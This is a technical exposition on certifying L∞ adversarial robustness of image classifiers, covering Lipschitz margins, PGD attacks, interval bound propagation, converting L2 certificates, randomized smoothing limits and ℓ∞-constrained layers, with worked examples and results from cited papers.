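# Certifying L∞ robustness with Lipschitz margins and ℓ∞-distance neurons

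## What a Lipschitz margin certifies, and in which norm

Certified robustness is a proven guarantee that no change to a particular input, up to a stated size, can alter the class a classifier predicts. Interest in such proofs goes back to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) credit two independent groups with discovering adversarial examples. They describe the following decade as a series of defences that withstood the known attacks but later failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

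An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. If the scores cannot change faster than some known rate as the image changes, and the top score leads the others by enough, no small perturbation can change the prediction. The rate is a Lipschitz constant and the lead is the margin. Together they give a safe radius around the image, which can be computed with a single run of the network. The meaning of that radius depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. Most networks of this type use the L2 norm, or ordinary Euclidean length, while the usual threat model in image classification uses the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value.

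### The L∞ threat model

A threat model states what an attacker may do. Let x be the image and δ the perturbation the attacker adds to it. The L∞ threat model allows every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. The attacker may therefore change every pixel value at once by up to ε in either direction, so the allowed images fill a box of side 2ε centred on x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this box to approximate the set of images a person would find similar to x, and left richer notions of similarity to future research.

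By convention, ε refers to images with pixel values between 0 and 1. One step of an ordinary 8-bit image is then 1/255, so ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) allows every colour value to change by up to eight steps in either direction. Researchers usually report results at 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image. On MNIST, a set of grey-scale handwritten digits, they usually use 0.3, which is possible because most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. ε has a ceiling because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

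At the usual ε, some classifier could in theory label every image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly throughout the L∞ box of radius ε around it. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a measurement by Yang and colleagues of how far apart images of different classes lie. Half the smallest L∞ distance is about 0.369 on MNIST and 0.106 on CIFAR-10. Both exceed the usual ε, on CIFAR-10 by a factor of more than three, so the boxes around images of different classes do not overlap. Finding a network that achieves this and also generalises to new images is a separate problem.

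### Surviving an attack and having a proof

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts somewhere in the box, computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixel values, moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇L(x_t, y) ),

where y is the correct class and Π is the clipping step. PGD accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after this search. Every error that PGD finds is a real error, but an input that survives may owe its survival to a poor search. PGD accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

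The bound can change considerably with the strength of the attack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of one network as 93.2% with 40 PGD steps from a single start, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a picture of an eight that a small network still classifies as an eight after 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classifies as a two.

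The robust radius at an input x is the distance from x to the nearest input that changes the prediction. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work showing that computing this radius exactly is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Researchers instead compute a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the robust radius. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. It can only underestimate the true robust accuracy at ε, which lies between certified accuracy and PGD accuracy.

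Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, report three CIFAR-10 accuracies for a network that is 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm by construction: 54.30% on unaltered images, 41.84% under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, and 40.06% certified. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 40.06% and 41.84%, and the 1.78-point gap consists of images that withstood the attack but were not certified.

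A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions. The method of proof behind these figures also varies between papers. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines certified accuracy through complete verification, a search that would settle every input given unlimited time, whereas certifying a Lipschitz network's prediction takes only a subtraction and a comparison.

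### From a margin to a radius

A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The norm on the left measures outputs and the norm on the right measures inputs. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes both norms in the symbol for the constant, which is useful because the same function can have very different constants in different norms. A function is 1-Lipschitz if the inequality holds with L = 1.

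Let g_1, …, g_K be the scores for K classes and y the correct class. The margin is

margin(x) = g_y(x) − (the largest g_j(x) over all j ≠ y),

which is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. Now suppose every score is 1-Lipschitz with respect to the L∞ norm of the image. A perturbation δ can lower g_y by at most ‖δ‖∞, and it can raise a rival score g_j by at most ‖δ‖∞. Their difference can therefore fall by at most twice that amount. In other words, the difference of two 1-Lipschitz scores is 2-Lipschitz:

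g_y(x + δ) − g_j(x + δ) ≥ margin(x) − 2‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand side is the same for every rival class and stays positive as long as ‖δ‖∞ < margin(x)/2, so half the margin is a certified L∞ radius. An image is certified at a given ε if margin(x)/2 > ε. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L rather than 1, the radius is margin(x)/(2L).

The factor 2 is exact when both scores change at the maximum rate in opposite directions, but otherwise it can be too conservative. For example, a classifier with one input and scores x and −x has a margin of 0.2 at x = 0.1, and its decision flips at 0, a distance of 0.1 away. If the second score is instead the constant 0, the margin at the same point drops to 0.1 and the formula gives a radius of 0.05, although the true distance is still 0.1. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of each difference g_y − g_j separately can avoid this loss, but it requires a bound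 for every pair of classes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a certifier of this kind for the L2 norm, and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses such pairwise constants in a training objective.

In the L2 norm the arithmetic comes out differently, because the usual guarantee covers the scores jointly. Let Δ = g(x + δ) − g(x) be the vector of changes in all the scores. If g is 1-Lipschitz from L2 to L2, then ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, so the squared changes of all the scores together sum to at most ‖δ‖₂². The lead of class y over class j falls by Δ_j − Δ_y. This is the inner product of Δ with a vector that has +1 in position j, −1 in position y and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

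Δ_j − Δ_y ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 · ‖δ‖₂.

The certified L2 radius is therefore margin(x)/√2. In the worst case, g_y falls and g_j rises by ‖δ‖₂/√2 each. In the L∞ norm, by contrast, the bound ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖∞ lets every score change by the full ‖δ‖∞ at once. If we know only that each score is separately 1-Lipschitz in L2, rather than the score vector jointly, the L2 radius drops back to margin(x)/2.

Both results are cases of one formula, which the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues states for a network with constant L when the same p-norm measures inputs and outputs:

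radius = (2^(1/p) / 2) · margin(x) / L.

The factor is 1/2 at p = ∞ and 1/√2 at p = 2. The two radii are measured in different norms, so the larger factor at p = 2 does not imply a stronger certificate for the same margin. Converting an L2 radius to L∞ divides it by √d for an image of d numbers.

### The Lipschitz constant as a gradient norm

The gradient of a differentiable score, the vector of rates at which the score changes with each pixel value, determines its Lipschitz constant. Take the linear score g(x) = w·x with weights w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). An L∞ attacker changes the score most by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the score by 0.5ε + 0.3ε + 0.2ε = 1.0ε. The multiplier is the ℓ1 norm of w, the sum of its absolute entries. An L2 attacker changes the score most by moving along w itself, and the multiplier is the ℓ2 norm of w, √0.38 or about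 0.62. So the score's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 in L∞ and about 0.62 in L2.

When the score g is nonlinear, its gradient varies with the input. The change in g from x to x + δ is the integral of ∇g·δ along the straight line between them, and Hölder's inequality bounds the integrand by either ‖∇g‖₁·‖δ‖∞ or ‖∇g‖₂·‖δ‖₂. The L∞ Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient over all inputs, and the L2 constant is the largest ℓ2 norm. The same rule holds for functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks, using the points where the gradient exists. The same calculation gives the sign step in PGD, which is the worst L∞ perturbation for the score's linear approximation.

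A score is 1-Lipschitz in L∞ only if its absolute rates of change with respect to all the inputs sum to at most 1 at every point. This severely restricts a score that depends a little on each of several thousand pixels. An ℓ∞-distance neuron, which measures the L∞ distance from its input to a stored vector, satisfies the condition because only the coordinate with the largest difference affects its output.

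### One image, from scores to a decision

Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm on CIFAR-10 images and gives a photograph of a cat the scores 0.52 for cat, 0.43 for dog and less for everything else. The margin is 0.52 − 0.43 = 0.09, and the certified radius is half that, 0.045. No perturbation of size ε = 8/255 (about 0.0314) can therefore change the prediction. At ε = 16/255 (about 0.0627), the test cannot prove this, though the prediction may still be stable. If the photograph had shown a dog and received the same scores, the prediction would be just as stable, but the margin would be −0.09 and the image would count as a failure at every ε.

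The certified radius depends on both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the margin from 0.09 to 0.9, but it also raises the constant from 1 to 10, so the radius is still 0.9/(2 × 10) = 0.045. Preprocessing can also change the radius. If pixel values are divided by 0.25 before they reach the network, the Lipschitz constant with respect to the original image is four times larger, and the radius shrinks to a quarter.

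Nearly every feed-forward network has a Lipschitz constant, as Brau and colleagues observe, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is easy to compute but typically very pessimistic, which makes the certified radius very conservative too. A useful method has to build a network with a small, known constant and then train it to produce large margins within that limit.

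### Interval bound propagation

The main alternative, interval bound propagation (IBP), needs no Lipschitz constant for the whole network. It passes the box of allowed images through the network layer by layer, computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every unit, starting from l = x − ε and u = x + ε at the input. For an affine layer, which maps z to Wz + b, Gowal and colleagues convert the bounds to a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a half-width r = (u − l)/2, and compute μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r, where |W| is the entrywise absolute value of W. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. An increasing activation such as ReLU is applied to each bound directly. IBP certifies the prediction if the lower bound on the correct score is above the upper bound on every other score. It takes about as much computation as two forward passes and never certifies wrongly, but its bounds are often loose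 because it ignores how units depend on one another. If two units both equal the same pixel value, their difference is always 0, yet IBP gives it the range from −2ε to 2ε. Gowal and colleagues found that networks trained against these bounds adapt to make them much tighter, and according to Kaulen and colleagues, state-of-the-art certified training still relied on IBP in 2026.

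## Converting an L2 certificate to L∞ and counting the loss

Dividing a certified L2 radius r by √d, where d is the number of values in the image, gives a certified L∞ radius: no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ < r/√d can change the network's prediction. This works for any L2 certificate, but the resulting radius is small, about r/55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Fitting the box into a ball

If ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, each of the d entries of δ has a square of at most ε², so

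‖δ‖₂² = δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ d·ε², and therefore ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√d.

The box of L∞ perturbations of size ε lies inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d, so a prediction that is constant throughout the ball is also constant throughout the box.

The two sides are equal when every entry of δ is either +ε or −ε, which puts δ at a corner of the box. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) base their main proof on the fact that such vectors are long in the L2 norm and short in the L∞ norm. Corner perturbations also show that no divisor smaller than √d is safe for every classifier. Suppose a classifier compares the sum of all pixel values with a threshold, and an image lies at L2 distance r from the decision boundary. The shortest path to the boundary changes every pixel value by r/√d, so an L∞ attacker with a budget just above r/√d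 succeeds.

The table gives the L2 radius that a network must certify to cover a given ε. For ImageNet, it uses the common image size of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels.

| Images | d | √d | ε | L2 radius needed | Values the ball lets an attacker move from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.1 | 2.80 | 7 |
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.40 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2/255 | 0.435 | 0 |
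| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.739 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 16/255 | 3.478 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 1/255 | 1.52 | 2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 388 | 8/255 | 12.17 | 148 |

Along the axis of a single pixel value, the box extends only ε from the image, while the ball extends ε√d. An L2 attacker can therefore concentrate the whole perturbation on a few values and change them completely. The last column, ε²d rounded down, gives the number of values that can be changed this way. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the attacker can turn 70 pixels from black to white, enough to draw a line two and a half pixels thick across the full width of the image. An L∞ attacker with the same ε cannot draw such a line. Some images in the ball almost certainly show a different digit, and a correct classifier should change its answer for them. The L2 route therefore looks hopeless for MNIST at ε =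 0.3, however good the network is.

Converting an L∞ certificate to L2 needs no division. The largest entry of a vector never exceeds its Euclidean length, so ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂, and an L∞ radius r is also a valid L2 radius r. A converted radius of 8/255 is still small by L2 standards, since the smallest radius that researchers usually report for L2 networks on CIFAR-10 is 36/255.

### When the division wastes robustness

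Whether the converted radius is far below the true one depends on how evenly the network's sensitivity is spread over the pixels. Take the lead of the correct class over one rival, g_y − g_j, and suppose it is a linear function of the image with gradient w and current value m. An L2 attacker needs a perturbation of size m/‖w‖₂ to bring the lead to zero, and an L∞ attacker needs m/‖w‖₁. The conversion certifies m/(√d·‖w‖₂). The true L∞ radius exceeds the converted one by the factor

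(m/‖w‖₁) ÷ (m/(√d·‖w‖₂)) = √d·‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁.

The ℓ1 norm of a vector lies between its ℓ2 norm and √d times its ℓ2 norm, so this loss factor lies between 1 and √d.

Suppose first that all 3,072 entries of w for a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, 1/√3072 or about 0.018. Then ‖w‖₂ = 1 and ‖w‖₁ = √3072, about 55.4. With a lead of m = 0.435, the L2 radius is 0.435 and the converted L∞ radius is 2/255. An attacker who moves every value by 2/255 in the worst direction lowers the lead by 55.4 × 2/255 = 0.435, to zero. The converted radius is therefore exact, and the loss factor is 1.

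Now let w have a single nonzero entry, equal to 1. Both norms are 1, the L2 radius is again 0.435, and the converted radius is again 2/255. But only one of the 3,072 pixel values affects the decision, and the attacker has to change it by 0.435, or 111/255, to alter the outcome. The true L∞ radius is 55 times the certified one.

Between these extremes, the factor falls quickly as more pixels contribute to the gradient. If k entries of w have equal size and the rest are zero, the factor is √(d/k). The conversion therefore loses a factor of 2 when the gradient is spread evenly over a quarter of the image, and about 3.2 when it is spread evenly over a tenth. If the entries of w are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, the factor is close to √(π/2), or 1.25, in high dimensions. The loss is large only when the output depends mainly on a small part of the image.

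A converted radius can be small for two reasons. If the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates, the network may be more robust to L∞ attacks than the certificate shows. If the gradient is spread evenly, the certificate is accurate and the network is fragile, so a better proof technique would not help. An L∞ attack can sometimes distinguish these cases. If PGD changes the prediction with a budget only slightly above r/√d, the certified radius is close to the true one for that image, but if PGD fails, either explanation is still possible.

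The gradient of a deep network changes from point to point, so a better certificate would need a bound on the gradient's ℓ1 norm throughout the box. Constraining the L2 Lipschitz constant to 1 bounds the gradient's ℓ2 norm by 1, and hence its ℓ1 norm by √d, which gives the same certificate as dividing the L2 radius by √d. A tighter certificate requires a separate calculation in the L∞ norm.

### What L2-Lipschitz networks certify after conversion

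Networks can keep their layers 1-Lipschitz in the L2 norm by using weight matrices that are close to orthogonal or exactly orthogonal, which means they preserve the length of a vector. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents a network that keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and replaces convolutions with shifts of the image features by one position. The paper compares this network with earlier designs, including AOL and BRO. AOL (Prach and Lampert, 2022) rescales the columns of each weight matrix so that the matrix's largest singular value is at most 1. BRO (Lai et al., 2025) builds orthogonal layers from reflections.

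The comparison covers L2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10. Dividing by 55.4 gives L∞ radii of 0.65/255, 1.30/255 and 1.95/255. The table shows the certified accuracy, in percent, at these converted radii. "Generated data" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

| Network | Generated data | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at L∞ 0.65/255 | Certified at L∞ 1.30/255 | Certified at L∞ 1.95/255 |
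|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRO | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated data, the oldest network in the table has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius, though it gives up about ten points of ordinary accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raises accuracy on unaltered images but lowers certified accuracy at 1.95/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding generated images to the training set largely fixes this. It raises BRO's certified accuracy at the largest radius by 12 points, more than the gain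 from one architecture to the next. The gains probably have a limit. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% of certified accuracy, so every further gain of that size requires twice as many images.

The usual L∞ benchmark of 2/255 needs an L2 radius of about 111/255, slightly more than the largest radius in the table. Certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows, so for these networks it is at most 49.0% at 2/255 without generated data and 55.8% with it, and probably a little lower.

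An attacker who has to submit an ordinary 8-bit image can change each value only by whole steps of 1/255. Against this attacker, a certified L∞ radius of 0.65/255 rules out no attacks, and radii of 1.30/255 and 1.95/255 both rule out only changes of at most one step per value. The figures in the middle column therefore apply to this attacker, reaching 59.2% without generated data and 68.6% with it.

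On ImageNet, the conversion leaves almost no certified radius. The largest LipNeXt model, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of images at an L2 radius of 1 and 41.2% at 36/255. For 224 × 224 images, these convert to L∞ radii of 0.66/255 and 0.09/255, both smaller than one 8-bit pixel step (1/255).

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a network would have to certify an L2 radius of 1.739, about four times the largest radius that Hu and colleagues compare. Between the last two columns, AOL loses 7.4 points and the best LipNeXt loses 12.8. If those losses continued linearly, AOL would reach zero at an L2 radius of about 1.36 and LipNeXt at about 1.04. These estimates are rough, because such curves often flatten out and a network trained for larger margins would lose less. Brau and colleagues note that the loss function can be adjusted to favour large radii, though this lowers ordinary accuracy.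 Even so, the gap to 1.739 is large. On this evidence, L2-Lipschitz networks give a usable L∞ certificate on CIFAR-10 up to about 2/255, and there is little reason to expect one at 8/255.

### Randomized smoothing

The second L2 route puts no constraint on the network. Randomized smoothing takes an arbitrary base classifier f and builds a new classifier from its answers on noisy copies of the image. Let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel value. The smoothed score of class y is the probability that f(x + η) = y, and the smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the prediction cannot change within the L2 radius

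r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution.

Cohen's formula is a Lipschitz margin in another form. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed score is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the L2 norm for every base classifier. The difference between two transformed scores is then 2/σ-Lipschitz, and dividing that difference by 2/σ gives the formula. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but makes the base classifier's task harder.

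Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so one classifies many noisy copies of the input and derives a lower bound on p_A that holds with high probability. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, and the computation it requires grows with the number of copies.

Suppose σ = 0.12, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 for a CIFAR-10 image. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the L2 radius is 0.12 × 2.33 = 0.28, and dividing by 55.4 gives an L∞ radius of 1.3/255. To reach 2/255 at the same noise level in the two-class case, p_A has to be about 0.99985, which means the base classifier can misclassify only about one noisy copy in 7,000.

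Blum and colleagues used this noise level for the strongest converted result in their comparison. They trained a 110-layer network with TRADES, which penalises the network when an attack changes its output. The attacks during training had an L2 radius of 0.435, chosen to match an L∞ radius of 2/255. After smoothing and division by √d, the classifier had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at 2/255 and an accuracy of 78.8% on unaltered images. An earlier smoothed classifier by Salman and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 60.8% and an accuracy of 82.1% on unaltered images. Neither used extra training data. Both had higher certified accuracy than the methods in the comparison that certify the L∞ box directly, the best of which had 54.0%. They also exceeded AOL's 49.0%, though with a weaker type of guarantee.

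At larger ε, the number of samples limits what can be certified. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label and the accepted chance of a false certificate is 0.1%, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. This gives a certified L2 radius of about 3.8σ, the largest possible for any image with that many samples. For σ = 0.12, the maximum L∞ radius is 2.1/255, so the noise level that works well at 2/255 cannot certify anything at 3/255. Certifying 8/255 requires σ of at least 0.46, and 16/255 requires at least 0.91, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The base classifier would have to recognise objects under this noise almost without error.

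### Why a different noise distribution does not help

Gaussian noise suits the L2 norm because it is the same in all directions. Other distributions work better for some other norms. Laplace noise, for example, gives good certificates in the ℓ1 norm. But two papers from February 2020 show that, under fairly general conditions, no distribution avoids the factor √d for the L∞ norm.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) covers noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels, symmetric around zero, and continuous, with variance σ². Kumar, Levine and colleagues study the largest radius that a certificate could guarantee for all base classifiers with given probabilities p_A and p_B.

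Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixel values. If the attacker raises every value by ε, the sum rises by εd. The noise terms partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attack therefore shifts the sum by εd/(σ√d) = ε√d/σ standard deviations, which grows with the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.12, the shift is 14.5 standard deviations. This perturbation is the same corner of the box that makes the division by √d tight.

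Making this precise, they prove that if p_A is at least 1/2, the L∞ radius is at most

(σ / (2√2·√d)) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

With σ = 0.12, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the bound is 3.9/255, while Gaussian smoothing certifies 1.3/255. A better distribution might triple the certified radius in this example, but it could not remove the √d factor. Kumar and colleagues derive a second bound for a narrower family that contains Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. This bound stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate as p_A approaches 1.

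Uniform noise between −b and b does much worse, even though it fills an L∞ box. Its L∞ radius is always below 2b/d for every value of p_A, where the divisor is the full dimension d rather than its square root. With a standard deviation of 0.12, the limit on CIFAR-10 is about 0.03/255.

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels. They ask what any distribution must look like if it guarantees an L∞ radius of ε for every base classifier whenever the gap p_A − p_B exceeds some γ. The noise η must then satisfy

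E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε²d²/800) · (1 − γ)/γ².

The argument has three steps:

1. If an attacker's shift v changes the noise distribution noticeably, some base classifier can detect the change, and its smoothed prediction flips. The guarantee therefore requires that shifting the noise by any v in the box changes the probability of any event by at most γ.
2. In one dimension, a distribution that hardly changes under a shift of length t must be spread out. Its mean square is at least (t²/200)·(1 − γ)/γ².
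3. The box contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular vectors that are short in the L∞ norm but have an L2 length of at least ε√(d/2). The noise must be spread out along every one of them, and by Pythagoras' theorem the contributions add up to the bound.

Dividing by d shows that the average squared noise per pixel grows in proportion to ε²d. A refinement shows that this growth applies to at least 99% of the pixels, so the noise cannot be confined to a few unimportant ones.

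The constant 800 is loose, as Blum and colleagues did not try to optimise it. For ε = 8/255 and a gap of γ = 0.5, the bound requires root-mean-square noise of 0.09 per pixel value on CIFAR-10, which a classifier can tolerate, and 0.61 on ImageNet, which would obscure most of the image. The theorem alone therefore does not rule out a useful certificate at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It does show that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do, because the variance that Gaussian noise needs grows with d at the same rate as the bound.

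However, a higher resolution does not necessarily lower certified accuracy. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ in proportion to √d, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The three curves of certified accuracy against L∞ radius were similar, probably because enlarging an image repeats its information across neighbouring pixels, so a classifier can average out the additional noise. Enlargement also increases L2 distances between images in proportion to √d. The growth of √d lowers certified accuracy to the extent that the additional pixels carry fine detail that the noise destroys.

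Both impossibility results assume that the certificate must hold for every base classifier. This generality is the main attraction of smoothing, because any network can serve as the base, but it means the certificate must also hold for a classifier that adds up all the pixels. Blum and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension of the images first, and leave this to future work. Neither theorem applies to a certificate that uses knowledge of the network itself, such as a known Lipschitz constant in the L∞ norm, which gives an L∞ radius without dividing by √d.

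## Bounding ordinary layers in the L∞ norm

The simplest way to avoid dividing by √d is to keep the ordinary affine layers and make each of them 1-Lipschitz in the L∞ norm. This constraint is easy to enforce, but it greatly limits the functions the network can represent. With the usual activations, for example, such a network cannot compute the larger of two numbers.

### Row sums and the ℓ1 ball

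Each output of an affine layer is a linear score, so its L∞ Lipschitz constant is the ℓ1 norm of its row in the weight matrix W. The constant of the whole layer is therefore exactly its largest row sum of absolute values:

‖W‖∞ = max_i Σ_j |w_ij|.

The layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of the weights in each row sum to at most 1, so that every row lies in the ℓ1 ball of radius 1. The bias does not affect the Lipschitz constant, and ReLU is 1-Lipschitz in every norm considered here, so a stack of such layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

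A gradient step can push a row out of the ball, and a projection brings it back to the nearest point inside. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, use an algorithm from Condat for this, which they chose because it is simple and runs well on a GPU. The projection reduces the size of every weight by the same threshold τ, keeps the signs, and sets to zero any weight smaller than τ. To find τ, sort the absolute weights into decreasing order u_1 ≥ u_2 ≥ … and take the largest K for which

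u_K > (u_1 + … + u_K − 1)/K.

The right-hand side is then τ. For the row (0.9, −0.6, 0.3, 0.1), whose absolute values sum to 1.9, K is 3 and τ is 0.8/3, or about 0.267. The projected row is (0.633, −0.333, 0.033, 0), whose absolute values sum to 1 up to rounding.

Sorting a row of n weights takes about n·log n operations. For rows of 5,120 weights, that is about 12 comparisons per weight at each training step, whereas a forward pass needs one multiplication per weight for every image in the batch. With 512 images in a batch, the projection adds only a few percent to the operation count, although GPUs sort less efficiently than they multiply matrices. The projection adds no operations after training.

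The more serious drawback is that the absolute values of each unit's weights can sum to at most 1. A unit that weights all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally computes an average, so changing one value from 0 to 1 moves its output by only 0.0003. If a unit instead puts all its weight on one value, its output changes as much as that value does but doesn't depend on the others.

### Two functions the constraint rules out

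The absolute value function is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

The two hidden units have weights 1 and −1, so the absolute values in each hidden row sum to 1. The output row is (1, 1), which sums to 2. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 2, twice the true constant. Halving the output weights satisfies the constraint, but the network then computes |x|/2, and its margins are half as large. Either way, the certified radius is half of what the true constant would give for |x|.

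The maximum of two numbers fares worse. For nonnegative inputs,

max(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂).

The hidden rows are (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the larger row sum is 2. The output row (1, 1) also sums to 2, so the product is 4. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, because the larger of two numbers cannot change by more than ε if each number changes by at most ε. Moving a factor of 2 from the first hidden row to the output gives row sums of 1 and 3, so the product falls to 3. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowers it to 2. No network that computes this maximum with activations acting on one unit at a time can have a smaller product, as proved below.

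In the L2 norm, a network can compute the same function with layers whose Lipschitz constants multiply to 1. It rotates the input by 45 degrees to get (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, takes absolute values, and rotates back, which makes one of the outputs the maximum. The rotations have an L2 constant of 1 because they preserve Euclidean length. In the L∞ norm, each row of the rotation matrix is (1/√2, ±1/√2), with an absolute sum of √2, so the two rotations give a product of 2. The orthogonal matrices that make L2 networks expressive therefore violate the L∞ constraint unless they only reorder the inputs and flip signs.

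### The limit for ReLU networks

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proved that no ReLU network that computes |x| has a product of row-sum norms below 2. The proof follows the slope of the output as the input moves along a straight line. It defines the slope's intrinsic variability as the total amount by which the slope changes, plus its absolute value at each end. For |x|, the slope jumps from −1 to 1 and has absolute value 1 at both ends, so the variability is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. For a linear function of slope 1, the variability is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

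A ReLU cannot increase the variability, and a row of weights can multiply it by at most the row's absolute sum. If the layers' norms multiply to k, the output's variability is therefore at most 2k along any line where the input moves at unit speed in the L∞ norm. The absolute value has a variability of 4, so it requires k ≥ 2. A zigzag with n turns between slopes 1 and −1 has a variability of 2n + 2, so it requires k ≥ n + 1, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. Dividing the margin by k then gives a certified radius k times smaller than the true constant would give. No finite k is enough for the sine function, which turns infinitely often.

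On MNIST, Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units and penalised the product of the two layers' norms. A moderate penalty increased the certified radii, but a stronger one lowered ordinary accuracy and eventually brought no further gain. Results on training images followed the same pattern, which suggests that the networks lacked expressive power and were not simply overfitting. Adding layers did not help, and the L∞ penalty became difficult to optimise. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.98 away in L∞ distance, so some classifier could certify a radius of 0.49 for them, far larger than the radii these networks achieved.

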